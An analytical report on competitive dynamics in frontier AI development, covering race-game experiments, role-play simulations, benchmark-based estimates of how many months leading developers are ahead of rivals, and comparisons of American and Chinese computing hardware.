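The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an Unsafe choice were then higher by a factor of about 2.3. In the preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the factor was about 1.3 for a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057, when the threshold is 0.05).

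People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. But in a model that includes both the player's first choice and the rival's last move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were only 1.2 times as high if the player had started with Unsafe, and 2.3 times as high if the rival had just played it. If a player's first choice is a rough sign of how careful they are, caution mattered less than what the rival did. That should worry anyone relying on a careful developer to stay careful when competing with a reckless one. It also gives some support to Anthropic's argument that a careful company can influence its competitors, since people were more likely to play Safe after a rival had. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading either result as cause and effect, because each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the race.

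The effect of race position, which gives the paper its title, is much more fragile. In the model that accounts for first-round choices, each extra step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Without first-round choices, the estimate is slightly smaller and p rises to 0.113. Both estimates apply only to choices made after a round in which both players chose Safe. For people who had just played Unsafe, the same models suggest that being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all situations, leaders played Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

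These results are hard to interpret because players can only get ahead in this game by playing Unsafe more often than their opponent. Leaders are therefore disproportionately people who like playing Unsafe, which could hide any tendency for a lead to make players more cautious. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts this tendency because a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. The experiment is compatible with that prediction but gives it little support.

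### Why the winners were less careful

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that winners had, on average, played Unsafe more often than losers. The rules of the game guarantee this result. Both players take the same number of turns, and only Unsafe choices make one faster than the other, so an outright winner must have made more of them. This is the same selection problem as in the 2019 model. The finding would apply to AI companies only if recklessness were also the main difference between fast and slow developers.

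Under these rules, a little recklessness can be enough to win. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, and one player always chooses Safe. A rival who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards will win by half a step. Even with the maximum risk at 90 per cent, that rival has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from always playing Safe and sharing the prize. A developer could therefore lose to a competitor that was nearly as careful.

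A one-step head start would leave the careful player just as likely to lose, and it would make the eventual winner three times as likely to suffer a setback. The rival would need three Unsafe rounds to win outright, which would raise the chance of a setback to 30 per cent, but overtaking would still be worth about 79 points, compared with roughly 10 for finishing second.

### Races without a safety choice

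Economists have long used similar games to study patent races, in which companies spend money on research and the first to finish wins the prize. Players in these games make no choice about safety, so the games isolate how a lead affects effort. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people in a Montreal laboratory play 470 such races. Players could invest nothing, a little or a lot in each round. If both invested, each also received a free point of progress, representing knowledge leaked from the other. These points never narrowed the gap, because the leader received them too.

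Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. As theory predicts, tied players invested the most and followers the least, since a follower with no quick way to catch up has little reason to spend money on a race it will probably lose. A safety shortcut changes this by giving the follower a risky way to catch up. How secure a careful leader is may therefore depend on whether its rivals can go faster by cutting corners, as well as on how far behind they are.

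Leaders in the experiment relaxed less than they could have. In theory, a leader at least two points ahead should drop its investment to 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, because the follower will give up. Leaders averaged about 1.5. That average includes some who were only one point ahead, where investing more can make sense, but the result gives little reason to assume that a comfortable leader will slow down.

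Results from other patent-race experiments have been less clear-cut. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a theory in which progress depends partly on luck. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. A 2005 experiment by Silipo is more relevant to plans for developers to slow down together. According to Kassab and Xie, its players could choose to do research jointly and were more willing to when they started level, but their cooperation broke down as they neared the finish.

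### Acting as governments and companies

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent the United States, China and large technology companies from each country. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of the game, which its designers had by then run 30 times. On each turn, which covers about two years, a team takes up to two political or commercial actions and divides its research effort among technologies. It can keep either decision secret. The technology tree ends with "radically transformative AI", which is roughly human-level AI or something beyond it. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

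*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as students and attendees of effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance. Some games were online and others in person, and the facilitators' rulings differed somewhat. Nobody varied the conditions systematically, so the games can suggest how a race might go wrong but can't establish the causes.

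In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the final technology a chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about the risks and in nearly every game at least one team had presented itself as a champion of AI safety. Companies typically left safety work until late or tried to get governments to pay for it. Some games included a pause before the final technology was within reach, and those games often avoided catastrophe.

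Leads were also insecure. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams often learned only near the end that a rival had taken their work. Several teams often reached the final technology on the same turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, so one team's precautions could not prevent a bad outcome if another's system was unsafe. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict. Such states resemble the hostile follower in the model by Stafford and colleagues, although in the game a follower could attack the leader directly instead of deploying a risky system of its own.

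Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. The facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to cheat.

Players tended to portray the Chinese government as at least as serious about safety as the American one, and companies as less responsible than either. Most of these players were from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Their portrayals reflect what such people imagine about China, so they provide hardly any evidence about the Chinese government itself.

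The facilitators helped design the game, ruled on what happened in it and co-wrote the analysis, partly from memory. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also built some of the conclusions into the rules. For example, the designers made companies race ahead of regulation unless governments act early. No rule forced a team to deploy, which makes the absence of delays more informative. But an average game lasted under five hours, and a team that waited might never have found out what waiting had achieved.

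### From players to developers

In the 2026 experiment, participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. People may gamble with such small sums in ways they would not with a company. Higher stakes could make a developer more careful, because it has more to lose, or more reckless, because the prize is so large. Real decisions also involve boards, investors, lawyers and employees, who might restrain a reckless chief executive or push a cautious one to hurry. The participants had an average age of 28, and the researchers did not select them for experience running a company. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI company would cut corners. The tendency to respond to a rival in kind is more likely to carry over to companies, since people do the same in many other repeated games, but it is less safe to assume that states would too.

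The experiment's rules limit its conclusions more than its sample does. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. People might have chosen Unsafe just as often without a competitor, because it paid more each round. Players also knew the exact risk they were taking, like the teams in the mathematical models, but real developers may not.

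A setback in this game also hurts only the player who suffers it, and the loser of the race is never at risk. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a player can score more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, someone who plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on will finish half a step behind and collect about 17 points in a nine-round race, while the winner can expect about 12. In a real race, coming second would not protect a developer from a rival's misaligned AI system. The experiment leaves out this fear of a rival's disaster, which restrains followers in *Racing to the Precipice*.

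A closer test of the plans for a careful leader would give one player a known head start, make any disaster hurt both players, and let the leader spend its extra time reducing the risk. None of these experiments offered players that choice.

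## How far apart the leading developers are

Karnofsky assumed Magma's lead for the sake of argument. To estimate how long a lead real developers have, researchers test released models, reduce each model's results to a single score, and compare release dates.

### From test scores to months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. One benchmark is not enough, because a test stops separating the best models once they can all pass it.

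The method comes from exam marking, where statisticians have to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability and each task a difficulty, then looks for the values that best reproduce all the results at once. In the simple version used by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

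1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. One more unit of capability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and two raise it to 88. The Epoch Capabilities Index works on whole benchmarks. It also fits a slope for each benchmark, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), because some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The scale has no natural zero, so it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

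The next step is to find when the leader first reached the follower's score. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 156.2 on 5 February and its GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 on 5 March, so the frontier passed Kimi K3's level between 4.4 and 5.3 months before Kimi K3's announcement. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score matters more than the choice between those dates, because its 90 per cent range of 154.7 to 159.7 corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months.

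Dividing a gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain gives a quicker estimate:

lag in months = 12 × gap ÷ points gained per year.

An 8-point gap equals 6.4 months of progress at 15 points a year, roughly the pace since 2024. If the pace doubled to 30 points a year, the same gap would equal 3.2 months once the leader had gained its last 8 points at the new pace.

The frontier advances unevenly. The best score rose by 0.3 points between August and October 2025, then by 11.4 points between October and the following April, a rate of about 21 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes 4.6 months. Converting points to months with the long-run trend can easily give an answer that is off by a month or two.

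### The leading American companies

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have topped the index since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Based on Epoch AI's dated scores, first place passed between companies nine times up to June 2026, and the median spell at the top lasted 84 days. OpenAI held first place for 86 per cent of that period. Anthropic and Google each had two spells, ranging from 16 days to 12 weeks. In eight of the nine changes, the new leader's lead was within the margin of error.

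The same dates show how long rivals took to match each record, which is a direct measure of past leads. The table starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

| Record-setting model | Released | Months until another company matched it | Months until a Chinese company matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
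| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

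The median lead was 3.5 months over the nearest company and 6.6 months over the nearest Chinese one. Only o3 stayed ahead of every rival for more than six months, and even that lead is doubtful, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after less than three months. The table leaves out three later records that no Chinese model had matched by the start of August 2026, when the oldest was five months old.

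Karnofsky's minimum lead for Magma is six months, and Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a company uses its own lead to work on safety, assumes a lead of two to nine months. The typical lead over the nearest company is less than six months and near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. If China were the only competitor, the lead would be just long enough for both. But a careful American company that stops to make its system safe also has to worry about other American companies, unless they are equally careful or have agreed to stop too.

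OpenAI regained first place in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee scores GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 represents less than two months of progress. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. A lead in programming may matter more than a lead in mathematics if the aim is to automate AI research.

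Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and by the end of the month each of them was first on some measure:

- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a rival scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. That was at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models tied at 62, as the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out.
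- GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used to compare the new releases. They thought it poor at software engineering.
- Gemini 4 Carbon led on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. OpenAI had no model in Arena's overall top ten, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

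The companies' own comparisons do little to show who leads, or by how much. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic's figures, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, show Fable 5.2 leading Gemini 4 Carbon by 8.7 points on a coding test and trailing it by 2.5 on office workflows.

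Some large American companies had been further behind. At the end of July 2026, the best models from Google, Meta and xAI all scored about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level the frontier had passed in December 2025. That put them more than seven months behind, level with China's DeepSeek and three points below Moonshot. Google was back among the leaders by November. Part of that recovery may reflect a change in measurement, since the July figures and most of the November ones use different tests. But it suggests that a well-resourced company can close a seven-month lag in less than seven months.

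### Chinese and open-weight models

Amodei argued in his essay on pacing that if American companies slow down by more than the American lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China persists whatever the measurements show.

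Most measurements put Chinese companies several months behind. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The measured lag drops when a strong Chinese model appears, then grows by a day each day until the next one. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on the index, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was about seven months behind. Kimi K3 cut the lag to less than five months the next day.

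CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points on that scale triple the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap therefore multiplies the odds by more than 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

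The gap can vary widely between skills. On Moonshot's own tests and others that scaling01 collected, Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill useful for AI research. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Computer hacking is another weak area. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, up from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier. It never reached the most serious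 stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test is a simulated break-in to a company network with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven of ten. The institutes did not estimate the gap in months. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone because they could run only a few tests on it.

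Open-weight models should be measured separately because anyone can download, modify and run them, so a careful leader has to consider everyone who might use one as well as its maker. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed, including Qwen3.7-Max and its successor Qwen4-Max. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months reported in an October 2025 analysis.

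Epoch AI puts the average gap in capability at 8 points, which would equal 6.4 months of progress at the long-run rate. A burst of progress the preceding winter explains much of the difference between that figure and the estimate of four months. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Eight points can therefore mean four months or more than eight, depending on the period used for comparison.

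### Who chooses the tests

Estimates made in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, and two of the models have very different lags on different tests.

| Follower | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index (Edwards and Emberson) | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests CAISI chose | About 8 |
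| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, deliberately or by training on data that resembles them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, it solved 74 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built to measure a similar skill, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An earlier CAISI evaluation found a similar pattern for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3 per cent on a public knowledge test, compared with 89.8 for GPT-5, but 40 per cent on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5.

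Tuning can't be the only explanation, because private tests also tend to be harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro did just as badly on hacking problems taken from a public training site, solving 32 per cent of them while GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. Tests like these require a model to carry out a long series of actions instead of answering a question, and the followers may be worse at that.

A revision of the other main index caused a similar jump. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights, and the best models that people could download were 26 points behind. Some of the increase probably reflects tuning to the old tests, but Artificial Analysis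 also changed the subjects and how much each one counted. Kimi K3.1 Pro still had the highest score on one of the nine tests.

The revision undermines the most dramatic forecast of convergence. scaling01 had extended the trends on the old version and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. The same extrapolation on the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no such crossover.

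But outsiders can't check private tests. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American testing centre, describes the centre as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The centre's evaluations of Chinese models respond to a directive from President Trump's AI plan. An office with that mission might prefer results that make American products look better. It could equally gain from making China look close behind, if it wanted stricter export controls. The centre did guard against bias in some ways, by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results and by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

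The Epoch Capabilities Index, an independent measure, closely matches the government's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model scores 149.2, just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old at the time. The government's broader conclusion, that China's frontier as a whole was eight months behind, is less well supported. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scores 151.0, a level the frontier had passed only five months earlier.

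A model can also score poorly because testers didn't get the best out of it, which researchers call poor elicitation. Changing a model's settings can affect its score more than the gaps between companies. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the revised Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

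CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at maximum effort with the developer's recommended settings, but it used a generic agent (the software that lets a model use tools and take actions) and limited how much text the model could process. It acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' for reasons like these. A company that builds an agent around its own model may get better results, as may anyone else who works on the model once its weights are public. On the other hand, scaling01 suspects that the American lead looks too small because few tests draw out the most that any model can do, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

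### How a gap of 3 per cent can be five months

According to Caixin Global (2026), the gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, and Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2026 put it at only 2.7 per cent. A gap of that size could still mean a lag of many months, because the best models improve by only a small percentage each year.

At the end of July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 3.2 per cent below the leader, Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The frontier gains about 14 points a year, so this 5.2-point gap is more than a third of a year's progress. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If every score were 1,000 points higher, the gap would shrink to 0.4 per cent, but the lag in months would stay the same.

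The percentage gap in Arena's ratings is almost the same as in the Stanford report. In the last full week of November 2026, the best model had 1,527 points and the best Chinese model had 1,488, or 2.6 per cent fewer. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

Arena scores are also slow to reflect progress that shows up on other tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had 1,503 points in IT之家's list, and the company's Fable 5.2, released nine months later, had 1,502. People choosing between two answers to an everyday question may not notice or need the newer model's extra capability. A developer that matches the leader on Arena could still be well behind at the research and programming that would matter in a race to human-level AI.

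Percentages are just as uninformative when a test is too easy. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both solved 96 per cent of the problems from a university mathematics contest, although they were eight months apart on the full set of tests.

### What the public scores leave out

All these comparisons date a model from its release, but developers finish their models earlier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. The analyst scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had been able to use a version since 24 February, and estimates that the model would score 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best public model on 24 February scored 156.2. If the staff version was as good as the one announced in April, Anthropic's lead over that public model was nearly five points, or about four months of progress at the usual pace.

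OpenAI released a model with a similar score on 23 April and must also have had it for some time before that, so Anthropic was not necessarily four months ahead. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies take longer to release theirs, partly because their safety testing takes more time. That would make the true American lead over China perhaps a month larger than the lead in released models. Counting unreleased models could either widen or narrow the gaps between American companies.

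The same analyst, scaling01, also forecast the lead by extending the trend in Chinese scores, and expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Separate trends for the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gave a lag of a little under nine months. Both figures are about twice Kimi K3's lag.

The gap may well be shorter than 11 months. Chinese companies took less time than that to match each of the ten records in the table above, and the estimate relies on a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Epoch AI later raised to 157.3. Extending a trend from past releases also assumes that followers will keep the same access to chips and the same opportunities to learn from the leader.

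A company deciding how long it can pause without falling behind would know how good its own unreleased model was, but it would have to guess about its rivals' unreleased models. If it judged its rivals by their public models, it would overestimate how long it could pause.

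## Computing hardware: who has it and how far it secures a lead

Whether a trailing developer catches up depends partly on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. A careful developer with much more compute than its rivals might stay ahead of them, or regain the lead after a pause.

### What compute is for

A developer with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments to test methods before using them in an expensive training run. It can also run more copies of a finished model, to serve customers or to do the company's own work. The think tank CNAS (2025) expected these advantages to reinforce one another, making it increasingly hard for countries with less compute to catch up.

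Final training runs use a smaller share of a developer's compute than the attention they get suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments. A rival with enough compute for one training run as large as the leader's may therefore still lack most of the compute the leader uses to work out what to train.

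As AI takes over research work, the number of copies of a model that a company can run matters more. If a model can do a researcher's job, a company with twice the compute can run twice as many copies. Until then, serving customers and running experiments compete for the same chips, so a company that wants more experiments has to buy more hardware or serve fewer users.

### Which companies have the chips

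Analysts add up different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. These H100-equivalents compare chips by how many 8-bit calculations they can do per second, ignoring memory and software. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has only about 15 per cent of the calculating power of its contemporary, the H200. Yet it is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Counting in H100-equivalents can therefore understate how many copies of a model a Chinese company can run.

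| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These are Epoch AI's estimates. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

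Google owns the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft has just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over one million. Epoch AI calculates that these five companies together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

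A developer with a very large cluster in one place doesn't necessarily have the most compute overall. xAI put about 100,000 chips into a single site in Memphis, a number that CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* took as the scale of the leading American training runs. But xAI was probably fifth in total compute at the end of 2025, and its successor, part of SpaceX, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Oracle has been building a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with the equivalent of more than 300,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

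Chips go to companies that can pay for them, whether or not those companies are careful. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, used about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI and nearly twice as much as SpaceXAI. It has since secured more compute because demand for its models was growing fast. A careful company can get hardware if its products sell, but one that gives up revenue for safety will have less to spend. Anthropic also depends on chips rented from competing developers, including Google and SpaceX, which might one day want the chips for themselves.

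More hardware has not reliably put an American company ahead. Google used about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but its best model in July 2026 was well behind Anthropic's. When the difference in compute is this small, researchers' skill and a company's choice of projects can matter more.

### Nine to one or sixteen to one

The difference between countries is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage over China at about nine to one. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours put it at roughly 16 to one.

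Parrack's figure covers all of each country's AI compute, for both research and deployment, as one of the paper's calculations shows. If China put half its compute into research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for deployment. If China starts with one unit and the United States with nine, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5.

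The higher figure comes from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* describes it as an advantage in compute for training AI, a narrower category than the "AI computing power" that 80,000 Hours mentions. Both figures could be right if the share of compute that American companies devote to training is about 1.8 times the share that Chinese companies do. The two estimates may also rest on different counts of China's chips.

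Other estimates of the ratio vary more widely. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States' share of compute capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China could use 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, but left out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The Institute for Progress counted only chips that manufacturers would produce in 2026.

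| Estimate | What it compares | Approximate US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | All compute capacity, 2025 | 6 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk | Everything China can use, including smuggled and rented chips, against the rest of the world | 6 to 1 |
| Parrack | National compute for research and deployment | 9 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Chips that five US companies own, against chips that Chinese companies own | 14 to 1 |
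| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Compute for training | 16 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Chips produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 1 up to 49 to 1 |

The lower ratios mostly count hardware China can use, while the higher ones mostly count hardware it owns or makes. A production ratio is a better guide to the future than to the present, because it shows how the totals would change if China had to rely on its own factories.

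National totals can also mislead. CSIS argues that a race depends on whether China can concentrate enough compute in one laboratory to match the American leader. It thought China had enough chips for a training run on the scale of xAI's in Memphis and might keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips, although training a frontier model could take millions by 2030. No single company controls all the American compute either, and Parrack estimates that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.

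Chinese compute also does not limit how widely Chinese models spread, because American data centres full of American chips serve them too (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

### Diminishing returns

Nine times the compute does not make research nine times as fast. Some experiments cannot start until others have finished, and researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute:

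pace advantage = √(compute advantage).

If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, nine times the compute gives three times the pace. In Parrack's paper, 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, which would make its research only 1.2 times as fast if both companies devoted the same share of their compute to research.

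The answer depends heavily on the exponent. If pace rose with compute to the power 0.3, nine times the compute would give 1.9 times the pace, while an exponent of 0.7 would give 4.7 times. The exponent may also change. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a compute advantage compounds, because more experiments lead to better algorithms and AI models increasingly do this research themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judged in April that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

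Diminishing returns apply much less to running copies of a model. Nine times the compute runs about nine times as many copies, which is why Parrack thinks the United States could slow its research and still have far more AI at work.

80,000 Hours reports that, based on compute alone, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind American ones, but tests show a gap of six and a half months. It attributes the difference to distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, which it says helps as much as having four times as many chips. These numbers are consistent if each halving of compute sets a developer back three and a quarter months. A 16-fold disadvantage is then four halvings, or 13 months, and quadrupling the chips removes two of them, leaving six and a half months. On the same scale, a nine-fold disadvantage would put a developer about ten months behind.

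### How American chips reach China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to computing power equivalent to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Of that total, about 1.03 million were rented abroad, 904,000 were made in China, 460,000 were bought legally and 452,000 were smuggled. As of October 2026, the Institute for Progress expected China to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year and 8.8 million by the end of 2027 if nothing changed. According to ServerNews, chips designed in the United States would make up about 65 per cent of the 2027 total.

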